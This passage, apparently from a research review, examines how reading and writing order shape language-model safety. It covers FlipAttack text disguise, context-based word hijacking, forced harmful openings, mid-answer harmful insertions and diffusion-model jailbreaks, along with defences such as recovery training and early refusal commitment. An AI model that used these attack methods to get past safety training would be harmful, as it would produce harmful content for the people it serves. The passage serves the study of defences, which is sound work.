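Even a large $D$ wouldn't identify the cause. Researchers could use activation patching to replace the states of "kill" in the second order with its states from the first order, which already encode the frozen program. If refusals fell, the unrevised states would be partly responsible. Researchers could also fine-tune two copies of one model on the same examples, one with the causal mask and one without. If the copy with the mask learned to handle late explanations as well as the other copy, the original problem would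 be mostly due to too little training on such examples.

The same design would work for missed harm. Each ordinary request would come with a stated purpose that makes it unacceptable, and the experiment would measure how often the model answers.

### Requests whose meaning becomes clear late

Some jailbreaks keep a model from recognising at first that a request is harmful. One kind disguises the text, so the model has to restore the original before the meaning is clear. Another uses the context to give an ordinary word a different meaning.

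*FlipAttack*, by Liu, He and colleagues (2025), belongs to the first kind. It disguises a request by rearranging the request's own text. Across eight models from 2024 or earlier, the average attack success rate was 79%, as judged by GPT-4, and ranged from 27.5% for Llama 3.1 405B to 94% for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers chose which version of the attack to use on each model.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success to left-to-right reading. They argue that a disturbance at the start of a text does more damage than one at the end, because a misunderstanding of early words affects everything after them. As evidence, they put a random string before or after 100 harmless sentences and measured perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is:

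$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. The average over seven models was 75 for the sentences alone, 477 with the random string after them, and 816 with it before them.

This test can't support the conclusion because each token's probability depends only on the tokens before it. A random string at the start can change the probability of every word in the sentence, while one at the end can't change any of them. The measure therefore misses any damage that late noise does to the model's understanding of the whole text, which is what matters when the model decides whether to answer.

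A second reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that training data probably contains very few instructions in this form. The model may have learned to refuse a request in normal wording without learning to refuse the disguised version.

One variant of the attack helps to separate the two explanations. It disguises each word separately but keeps the words in their original order, so it should be much weaker if the attack depends on disturbing the order of the sentence. However, the main test of GPT-4 Turbo used this variant, and it succeeded 94% of the time. The variant also breaks words into unusual pieces, raising the average number of tokens from 14 to 31. Both facts favour unfamiliar text as the explanation.

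Unfamiliar tokens aren't the whole explanation either. Another variant moves whole words without altering them, which hardly changes the number of tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were vulnerable to this variant and all the others. But a sentence with its words out of order is also unfamiliar, so this result doesn't show that left-to-right reading is the cause.

The attack also works only if the model eventually understands the request. When Liu and colleagues asked models to restore disguised harmless sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output matched the originals almost perfectly (99.5%), and the attack succeeded against it 88% of the time. Since the model can read disguised text this well, it probably starts on what looks like a puzzle and doesn't reconsider once the solution turns out to be harmful.

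A better test would be to train a model to refuse disguised requests while keeping the causal mask, then try it on kinds of disguise that were not in its training data. If refusals improved only for the kinds it was trained on, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation.

### Late in the text or late in the network

*In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) studied the second kind of attack, in which earlier sentences give a harmless word a harmful meaning, so that the request itself contains only the harmless word. With one sentence of context, the attack succeeded 74% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B. The commercial models in the study were GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024.

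Here the information that changes the meaning comes before the request, so the causal mask doesn't hide it from the model at the substituted word. Any delay in adopting the new meaning happens inside the network. For 29 requests on which the attack worked, Yona and colleagues decoded the state of the substituted word at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B. The lower layers encoded its ordinary meaning and the higher layers its new, harmful one. The ordinary meaning still dominated at layer 12, where earlier work had found that changing the states affects refusal most.

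They suggest that the model checks for harm before the new meaning has formed. This is possible because each layer can draw only on the layers below it. If a word's meaning forms in a higher layer than the check, the check can't use it, even when every relevant word came early in the text.

| | Late in the text | Late in the network |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives late | a word that changes the meaning | a layer whose states encode the new meaning |
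| What cannot draw on it | the states of earlier tokens | lower layers, at every position |
| Could bidirectional attention help? | yes | not by itself |
| Could written reasoning help? | yes, new tokens can draw on the whole prompt | yes, if the model writes the meaning in plain words, which then pass through every layer |

Yona and colleagues offer a second explanation, in which the word's state mixes both meanings. The harmful part might be strong enough to shape the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal. Results from Gemma-3-27B fit this account. One sentence of context was enough to get harmful answers, but adding more sentences led to more refusals, as if the harmful meaning had become strong enough for the model to recognise.

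The two explanations could both be partly right, but other evidence weakens the idea that early layers determine whether a model refuses. Wu and colleagues found that the influence of words like "dangerous" was concentrated in the first 15 layers, which seems to support that idea. However, Zhang and colleagues could still raise or lower refusals in all eight of their models by changing the states about 88% of the way up the network. In Qwen3.5-4B, most of an alarming word's effect on the end of the prompt came from feed-forward steps in late layers. A model may therefore detect an alarming word early and turn it into a refusal much later. An intervention worked best at layer 12 in one model, but that doesn't mean the refusal was already determined by that layer.

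None of this work tracked both refusal and the word's new meaning across layers during such an attack. Researchers could study how the two interact by copying the harmful meaning into the word's state at a lower layer. If the model then refused, the new meaning had been forming too late to trigger refusal. If it still answered, mixed meanings or gaps in its training would be more likely explanations.

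Two recent methods address the gap between recognising harm and refusing. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues built a detector that combines signals from many layers instead of relying on the last one. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions stay linked in both the prompt and the answer. Keeping them linked in the answer could matter most for disguised requests, whose meaning may become clear only after the model has begun to write.

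## The first words of the answer, in left-to-right and diffusion models

A model that recognises a harmful request only after it has started to answer has to change course in the middle of its own text. This is hard for a decoder-only model, because every token it writes becomes input for the next one. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

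$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

so each choice depends on all the choices before it. Take the harmless question "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" If the answer opens with "I'm sorry, but I", the likeliest continuation is a refusal, even from a model that would usually have helped. If it opens with "Press", a refusal would be a strange way to finish the sentence. The model can still attend to the whole question in both cases, but it now also attends to its own opening.

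### Safety training that reaches only a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much a model's safety depends on its opening. They used 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then took base models, which have had no safety training, and forced their answers to begin with a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

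| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Ordinary text contains enough apologies for a base model to learn how they continue. Safety training could therefore look successful even if it only made the model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal.

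To find out whether it does more, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at every position of a harmful answer. They measured the difference between the two models' predictions as

$$D=\sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v)\log\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. $D$ is zero if the predictions are identical. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, in both the Llama and the Gemma models. A few words into a harmful answer, then, the chat model predicts almost the same continuation as a model that never had safety training. When the researchers supplied more and more of a harmful answer themselves, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

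Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and suggest two causes. People who write training examples have no natural reason to write an answer that starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets scores for its own answers. Once these nearly always open with a refusal, it is almost never penalised for what it would write after a bad start.

Shallow training is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

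### Why training might favour the opening

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a third cause, autoregressive consistency, which they define as a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. In the strict version, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next token of a training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$.

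Such a model has little left to learn from the later tokens. If the correct token has probability $p$, its loss is $-\log p$, and training pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a word near the end a probability of 0.95. The push is about 20 times stronger for the first word (0.98) than for the later one (0.05). Training therefore changes little beyond the opening.

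Lyu and colleagues prove a general form of this for two common kinds of safety training, imitation of good answers and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Let $A$ be the table of how much each token's probability changes when each token's score changes slightly. After position $t_c$, the sum of its squared entries obeys

$$\|A\|^2<2\epsilon$$

The later tokens' share of each update shrinks with the square root of $\epsilon$ and stays small as long as training takes a limited number of small steps.

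The proof needs probabilities close to one, but on 256 harmful instructions with paired refusals and harmful answers, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the later tokens probabilities of only around 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is 1, which every probability distribution satisfies, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the measured values. In the simpler calculation, half of the maximum push would remain. Lyu and colleagues present their measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea. The argument explains why the opening gets a stronger training signal, but not why the rest would get almost none. The two causes that Qi and colleagues suggest could account for the difference.

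If consistency is the problem, though, a shift to harmful text should be hard to reverse anywhere in the answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continued the harmful text in more than 75% of cases, so a long refusal gave little protection. This attack requires control over the model's output, which anyone who runs an open model has.

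### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal. Lyu and colleagues extended this to the whole answer. For each harmful request, their method considers 32 places where a refusal could go wrong. At each place it calculates

$$\Phi=\overline{\log P}(\text{harmful continuation})-\overline{\log P}(\text{refusal})$$

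where the bar means an average per token. The method picks the place with the highest $\Phi$, where the model is most inclined to continue the harmful text, and trains the model to refuse from there. Half of the weight in training goes to ordinary requests, to keep the model useful.

The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra training and then forced 25 or 100 harmful tokens into its answers. The table gives the attack success rate:

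| Extra training | In the middle, 25 tokens | In the middle, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusing after a harmful start | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusing after harm at the worst of 32 places | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Adding more ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. The new method did much better than the older one against harm in the middle of an answer, but no better against harm at the start. With Gemma-2-9b-it, the new method did worse against harm at the start (29.2% compared with 22.6% for 100 tokens).

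The method also lowered the success rate of a prompt-based attack from 34.5% to 2.5%. The baseline was the original model with no extra training, so other forms of safety training might have achieved part of the drop.

All these models kept the causal mask and still wrote from left to right. A decoder-only model can evidently learn to abandon a harmful answer it has begun, at least in situations similar to those it was trained on.

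### When the decision comes before the words

The first word of an answer need not be the point at which the model settles on it. Qwen3-4B, for example, settled on a yes or no well before writing it. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang and colleagues define this kind of commitment from the probabilities of the model's own continuations. At each token $t$ of the reasoning, they add up the probabilities of all the set phrases that would state "yes", do the same for "no", and compute

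$$\delta_t=\log P(\text{yes}\mid\text{text up to }t)-\log P(\text{no}\mid\text{text up to }t)$$

The threshold of about 88% corresponds to a lead of 2 for the eventual answer, since $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$. The seemingly simpler test of letting the model finish its answer from each point would fail for a model that always picks the most likely token, because it would write the same text again and every point would look like a commitment.

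The earliest commitments came in a task that asked which of two sums was larger. The verdict appeared after about 37 tokens, but the model had settled on it some 31 tokens earlier, after writing only five or six tokens of its working. The model also settled on eight wrong answers before stating them, by 18.6 tokens on average. The effect appeared in three other models, from the Qwen2.5 and GLM-4 families. The gap between settling on a verdict and stating it was shorter when the researchers used stricter formats in which they could always identify the verdict.

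A monitor might detect such a decision from the hidden states. A linear readout at layer 21 recovered $\delta_t$ with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 when the researchers trained it on the same kind of prompt. When they trained it on other prompts and then changed the wording, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.44. The definition also relies on hindsight, because nobody can know during the answer whether $\delta_t$ will change sides later.

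Zhang and colleagues did not study refusals, but other researchers have found that a refusal forms at the last tokens of the prompt, before the model has written anything. An opening such as "I cannot" may then only express a decision already made. Forced openings are interesting because they put the written words in conflict with that earlier decision.

### What a forced opening changes inside the model

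Kwon forced several models to begin their answers to harmful requests with words of agreement. Refusals fell from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. The causal mask prevents the forced words from changing any hidden state in the prompt, so a probe at the last prompt token gives the same harm score with and without them. The requests that Qwen answered after the forced words had an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1.

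Here the early states are right and the later words mislead the model, whereas in the sentence about the deer the early states held a wrong reading that later words had to overcome. A monitor that reads only the prompt is immune to this attack because the mask stops later words from changing the prompt's states. It can still miss harmful requests for other reasons, such as unfamiliar wording.

Kwon then tested where in the answer the refusal is lost. Adding the harm signal back into the first half of a short answer restored refusal in 42% of cases, about the same as adding it to the whole answer (41%). Adding it to the first generated token restored refusal in only 9% of cases, and adding it to the second half did so in 6%, even at double strength. The decision therefore seems to depend on a stretch of several tokens near the start, including the forced words.

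Kwon tested whether the forced opening disables something specific to safety by preventing the early part of the answer from attending to the forced words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in a control that removed an equal amount of attention elsewhere. In the base model, which has no safety training to disable, blocking the same attention reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Most of the opening's influence therefore comes from the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, which supports the account by Lyu and colleagues. Direct attention to the opening is only one route for this influence, since most answers still did not become refusals when it was blocked.

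Grammar adds to this pressure. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) studied harmful prompts that stop mid-sentence. Models answered these more often than complete questions, and when they did refuse, they usually finished the sentence first. The researchers found neurons (single units within a layer) whose activity correlates with ending a sentence, and others whose activity correlates with continuing it. Strengthening the sentence-ending neurons made refusals come sooner, but doing so too much produced unrelated text.

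Training the models to refuse in the middle of a sentence did not generalise well. It helped Llama-3.1-8B with some kinds of unfinished sentence, but barely changed results or made them worse on others. Qwen3-4B produced harmful content more often after the training. Kim and colleagues suggest that the abrupt refusals clashed with Qwen's tendency to reinterpret harmful requests in a safe way.

### How a diffusion model fills in an answer

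If the opening has so much influence because the model writes it first, a different writing order might weaken it. The masked positions in a diffusion language model are blanks to fill in and have nothing to do with the causal mask. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, describe the procedure for two open models, LLaDA and Dream:

1. The model receives the prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks, for example 128.
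2. It processes everything with bidirectional attention and computes a probability for every token at every position.
3. It selects some of the blanks and fills each with its likeliest token. A common rule is to select the blanks with the most confident predictions.
4. It repeats the last two steps, now drawing on the words already filled in, until no blanks remain.

In symbols, with steps counting down to zero, position $i$ changes from step $t$ to the next as follows:

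$$x_{t-1}^{i}=\begin{cases}\arg\max_v P(v\text{ at position }i\mid x_t) & \text{if } i\in C_t\\ x_t^{i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the whole text at step $t$, including its blanks, and $C_t$ is the set of blanks selected for filling. An invented answer to "Is the meeting still on Thursday?" might develop like this:

| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
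|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | blank | blank | blank | blank | blank |
| First | blank | blank | blank | on | Monday |
| Second | blank | it's | now | on | Monday |
| Third | No, | it's | now | on | Monday |

The diffusion model has already filled in "Monday" when it chooses "No", whereas a left-to-right model would have to choose "No" first. But the second case of the formula leaves filled positions unchanged, so the model can revise its prediction for a blank only until it fills that blank. A diffusion model can therefore still commit prematurely, but the risk comes from the words it fills in first, wherever they appear.

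The two orders may also differ less in practice than in principle. Xie, Song and Luo (2025) found in *Where to Start Alignment?* that diffusion models strongly tend to fill in their answers roughly from left to right.

### The first steps instead of the first words

Wang and colleagues tested the influence of early steps by fixing a short phrase in the answer before the first step. The phrase either refused or agreed, and they placed it at different points of a 128-token answer. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests:

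| Phrase and model | No phrase | At the start | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, LLaDA chat model | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Agreement, Dream chat model | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Refusal, LLaDA base model | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Refusal, Dream base model | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

The start of the answer still matters most in a diffusion model, even though the model could fill it in last. Phrases elsewhere matter too. Wang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models have their own version of shallow alignment, tied to early denoising steps.

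The agreement results can be explained without later text influencing earlier text. In one published example, the answer opens with a refusal and turns harmful only after the fixed phrase. Lyu and colleagues produced the same pattern in left-to-right models. The refusal results for LLaDA are stronger evidence of such influence. Unsafe answers fell by half when the refusal was placed three quarters of the way through, even though most of the answer came before it. The refusal probably changed the text before it, though the automatic judge may also have rated answers as safer because they contained a refusal.

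Timing had a separate effect. Fixing a single refusing word made base models safer only when the researchers did it in the earliest steps, and the benefit had nearly gone by about the eighth step.

In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was at some point the most likely choice for one of the first 16 positions, but the model filled it in only 4.1% of the time. The refusal signal stayed above a set threshold for 7 steps on average, compared with 21 in safe answers. Other words became more likely than the refusal word before the model filled the position.

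Wang and colleagues therefore changed the filling rule so that the model writes a refusal as soon as the refusal signal has stayed strong for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, unsafe answers fell from 28.8% to 23.3% in LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% in Dream, with almost no loss of accuracy in maths or in sorting news articles. Early commitment improves safety here, but it could also cause over-refusal, because a question about killing a frozen program might briefly raise a refusal signal that would otherwise have faded. The maths and news tests are poor checks for this problem because their content rarely sounds harmful.

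The studies disagree about which part of an answer safety training should target. Xie and colleagues concluded that the middle tokens matter more than the first ones and trained a model to refuse in the middle, but the results in the table above suggest targeting the start. *A2D* (2025) avoids this choice by proposing safety training for any filling order and any step.

### Attacks made for left-to-right models

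Diffusion models resist some attacks that work on left-to-right models. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that searches for a prompt likely to make the model begin with agreement. The attack succeeded in 16% of attempts against LLaDA-1.5, while earlier work reported about 50% for Llama-3-8B. Words of agreement sometimes appeared in LLaDA's early predictions, but later steps often replaced them with a refusal.

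He and colleagues explain this with a model of falling risk. Let $D_t$ be the probability that the text at step $t$ is unsafe. They assume that each step multiplies this risk by a factor $\alpha_t$ below one at most, so that after $T$ steps

$$D_0\le D_T\prod_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

If the risk starts at 90% and each of 32 steps removes 5% of what is left, it ends at about $0.9\times 0.95^{32}\approx 17\%$. This result depends on the assumption that every step reduces the risk. In the measurements on LLaDA-1.5, the average risk did fall over the steps, but a text counted as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals. Early predictions are often garbled, so the count of refusals could rise simply because the text becomes more coherent.

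The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the fading refusals that Wang and colleagues observed, since later steps can remove an early refusal as well as an early agreement.

He and colleagues also found limits to this protection. An attack that surrounds the request with harmless structured text kept the estimated risk high through all the steps. On the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, it succeeded 86% of the time against LLaDA, 87% against LLaDA-1.5 and 33% against Dream. In a small manual test, it also worked on 5 of 10 requests to Google's commercial model Gemini Diffusion. The attack works through the prompt alone, and earlier versions succeeded against left-to-right models. Its success here is therefore evidence that diffusion doesn't prevent such attacks, but it doesn't show that diffusion causes the weakness.

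### A weakness of two-sided context

Other attacks do depend on how diffusion models work. These models fill each blank using the words on both sides of it, so later text in the answer can influence earlier text. A left-to-right model has no text after the token it is writing. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four diffusion models on HarmBench. Attacks carried over unchanged from left-to-right models succeeded 0% to 44% of the time, while the strongest attack that relied on context from both sides succeeded 61% to 77% of the time.

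This resembles the forced openings in left-to-right models. In both cases, the model makes the rest of the answer fit a part that somebody else supplied. Bidirectional attention gives an attacker more places to insert such text. It might also let a refusal anywhere in the answer spread to the text before and after it, as seems to have happened in LLaDA's base model.

### Is the comparison fair?

None of this establishes that diffusion models are safer or less safe than left-to-right models, because the comparisons change too much at once:

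| Comparison | Size | Training data | Safety training | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B | similar | different | different | the two figures come from different papers |
| He and colleagues, three diffusion models and GPT-4o | unknown for GPT-4o | different | different | GPT-4o is a commercial product |
| Vicentino, two small models | 163 and 124 million parameters | same | none | training task and method of choosing words |

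The gap between 16% and about 50% is especially hard to interpret. To make the test comparable, He and colleagues forced LLaDA-1.5 to fill in its answer strictly from left to right, so the freedom to write in any order can't explain its resistance. The resistance could come from bidirectional attention, the repeated predictions for each blank, or different safety training.

Differences in safety training alone can produce gaps this large. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 13 model families and found that several released in mid-2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year older. Diffusion models also differ from one another in safety. In tests by Gan and colleagues, harmful requests made without any attack succeeded 0% of the time against Dream and 29% of the time against MMaDA, another diffusion model.

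The measurements are also uncertain. All three studies of attacks tested LLaDA on JailbreakBench with the same published attack for diffusion models. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 8%, Gan and colleagues 70%, and He and colleagues 81%. They used different automatic judges and probably different settings. Because results for the same attack on the same model vary this much, a 34-point difference between two models from two papers is weak evidence about their design.

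Vicentino (2026) came closest to a controlled comparison in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, training a left-to-right model and a diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for the same number of steps. Of 1,000 stories by the left-to-right model, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% had a five-word opening that no other story shared. Of the diffusion model's stories, 93.4% had a unique opening by the same measure. Vicentino attributes the difference to the order in which the models write.

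Yet the diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters and a different training task. Vicentino ran it with a penalty on repeated words and more randomness at first, and these settings alone could produce more varied openings. Neither model had safety training, so the experiment can't show whether varied openings would make refusals more or less reliable.

Converting an existing left-to-right model into a diffusion model, as Dream's developers did with Qwen2.5-7B, controls for more differences between the two. But conversion usually changes several things at once. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) lists the training objective, attention pattern, token masking and generation method among the things conversion methods adapt. The chat versions of Dream and Qwen also had different safety training.

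The effect of attention direction is hard to isolate because training on next-token prediction requires the causal mask. Experiments on prompts avoid this problem because the model doesn't have to predict the prompt. To test the effect on the answer, researchers would have to train two copies of a model to fill in blanks and let only one use later words.

If both copies had identical safety training, any remaining gap in refusals would come from the direction of attention. Running each copy once from left to right and once in free order would then separate the effect of attention from that of writing order. Researchers would also need to adapt the attacks to each version, or the test would again favour whichever model the attacks were not made for.

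## Robots, chatbots and filters that decide before the input ends

A diffusion model can fill in "Monday" before it chooses "No", but a robot listening to a person can't use words that haven't been said yet, whatever attention mask its model has. The speaker may follow "Pick up the red cup" with "no, the blue one", so the robot has to either act on the words so far or wait for more. A chatbot has the same choice when a user explains a task over several messages, and so does a safety filter that checks an answer while a model is writing it.

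### A robot that acts in mid-sentence

Khan's robot system, EarlyCommit, makes this choice after every recognised word. Khan's example is a request that begins "could you grab the red cup" and goes on to describe where the cup stands and ask the robot to bring it over. If there is only one red cup on the table, the sixth word settles which object the speaker means, more than four seconds before the request ends.

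After each word, a text classifier gives every object a probability of being the one the speaker means. These raw probabilities can be too confident, so the system rescales them. If $p_k$ is the raw probability of object $k$, the rescaled one is

$$\tilde{p}_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all the objects. Khan chose $T$ on separate instructions so that objects with a probability of 90% would be right about 90% of the time. The result was 5.29, which turns a raw probability of 99% into 70% when there are two objects. From the second word onward, the robot makes its final choice as soon as one object's rescaled probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9. If the sentence ends before any object reaches the threshold, the robot asks which one the speaker meant.

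Khan tested the rule on 1,500 generated instructions per condition, of which 1,250 described exactly one object. With familiar wording, the system chose the right object for 99.8% of those 1,250 and never chose a wrong one. On average, it decided 0.79 seconds before the instruction ended. With unfamiliar wording, such as "crimson" for "red" or simulated errors in speech recognition, it chose correctly in 56% to 77% of cases, chose wrongly in 4% to 5%, and made no choice in the rest.

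When the system did commit on unfamiliar wording, it was right 92% to 95% of the time, better than the 90% the threshold is meant to guarantee. But it was still overconfident. In the condition that combined all the changes in wording, readings with a probability above 90% had an average probability of 98%, but only 92% to 95% of them were right. Raising the threshold $\tau$ from 0.85 to 0.95 didn't help, because it changed no decisions.

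The choice of instructions for setting $T$ also matters. When Khan set it using words from the classifier's training data, $T$ was 0.61, which makes the probabilities more extreme instead of less. Wrong choices on unfamiliar wording rose from 5.0% to 15.2%.

All these tests used text instead of live speech, and none used a physical robot. Some speakers in the generated instructions say "er", but they never change their minds about which object they want.

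### Act now or wait

Whether a robot should act early depends on the cost of a mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that its current choice is right and $q$ the probability that it would choose correctly after hearing the whole sentence. Let $d$ be the delay in seconds and $E$ the cost of a wrong grasp, expressed as seconds of lost time. The expected costs are

$$\text{act now: } (1-p)E \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } d+(1-q)E$$

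so acting now is better when $(q-p)E<d$.

In this example, $p$ is 0.94, which is within Khan's range, and the delay is one second, close to the time EarlyCommit saves. The other values are invented. Suppose $q$ is 0.99 and a wrong grasp wastes 10 seconds, because the robot has to put the cup back and fetch another. Acting now loses $0.06\times 10=0.6$ seconds on average and waiting loses $1+0.01\times 10=1.1$ seconds, so the robot should act now.

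If the robot might knock over a full glass and cleaning up takes 60 seconds, acting immediately adds 3.6 seconds on average and waiting adds 1.6, so it should wait. An overconfident robot that believed its choice was 98% certain would expect acting to add only 1.2 seconds, and would wrongly go ahead.

Now suppose that some speakers change the object in their last words, as in "Pick up the red cup, no, the blue one". An early choice is then right only if the robot understood the first part and the speaker sticks to it. The table assumes that a robot that waits handles the correction as well as any other sentence:

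| Speakers who change the object | Early choice is right | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting is better if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.0% | 0.60 s | 1.10 s | 20.0 s |
| 5% | 89.3% | 1.07 s | 1.10 s | 10.3 s |
| 10% | 84.6% | 1.54 s | 1.10 s | 6.9 s |

A few late corrections are enough to reverse the decision. The threshold doesn't protect against them, because Khan set the probabilities using instructions that had no corrections. The robot could be equally sure of the red cup in all three rows.

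The robot could also split the action into parts. Reaching towards the cup is easy to undo, but closing the gripper may not be. If turning back takes only 2 seconds, reaching early loses 0.31 seconds on average even in the last row, compared with 1.02 for waiting. A developer could let the robot start reaching at the threshold and keep updating the probabilities, but allow it to grasp only after the sentence has ended.

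### Answering before the question is complete

Chatbots can make the same mistake over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one conversation, the user starts by asking, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The user then explains that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and adds in the last message that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A chatbot that answers before the last message would say three hours, but the right answer is five because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

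Across six kinds of task and 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the user gave the instruction in pieces over several messages than when the user gave it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces in a single message as a list, scores reached 95% of the level for the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The causal mask can't explain the drop, since it applied whether the pieces came in one message or several.

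Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score in a model's best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. So the models could often still solve the task, but much less reliably. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. They wrote longer replies, which left more room for assumptions about what the user wanted.

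Models scored lower when they answered early. In the coding and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. The simulation accepted a correct answer at any point, so models that answered early had more attempts and still did worse. But this is only a correlation. The problems that models answer early may be harder. A correct first answer also ends the conversation, so it may count as late only because no turns follow it.

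A test with a recap is better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. When the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of each conversation, GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces as a list in a new conversation. The information is the same, so the remaining 14-point gap comes from what the user and the model had already written. The model's own answers probably account for part of the gap. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with every attempt, as if the model were adding to its old solution instead of starting again.

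Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models became much less reliable when an instruction came in two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference. A user who adds one important condition in a second message may therefore get a worse answer than one who includes it from the start.

The consequences are worse when the answer is an action. In one of the six tasks, the model has to write commands to other software, such as a calendar. In a real product, the software may carry out a premature command before the user sends the next message.

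### Do 2026 models still do this?

The problem is smaller in newer models but remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team found a 33% drop in accuracy in these models, compared with 39% in earlier ones. Some of the newer models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on five models in September 2026. When the instruction came in pieces, scores on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on complete instructions, but Luna lost the least, so how well a model follows a complete instruction doesn't determine how well it handles one that comes in pieces.

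The effect also occurs when a model answers factual questions using a search system. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), 5.6 Luna was the best of ten models in both formats, but it still lost 5.4 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The loss was statistically significant in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset.

Li and colleagues then tested how much of the drop comes from the model's own replies. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but results varied widely. Scores rose by 22.3 points on commands to software and fell by 13.3 on programming, where the earlier replies may have contained useful code. DeepSeek's score fell by 14.9 points. Replacing the replies with neutral text of the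 same length had almost the same effect as "Acknowledged", so the benefit doesn't come from shortening the conversation.

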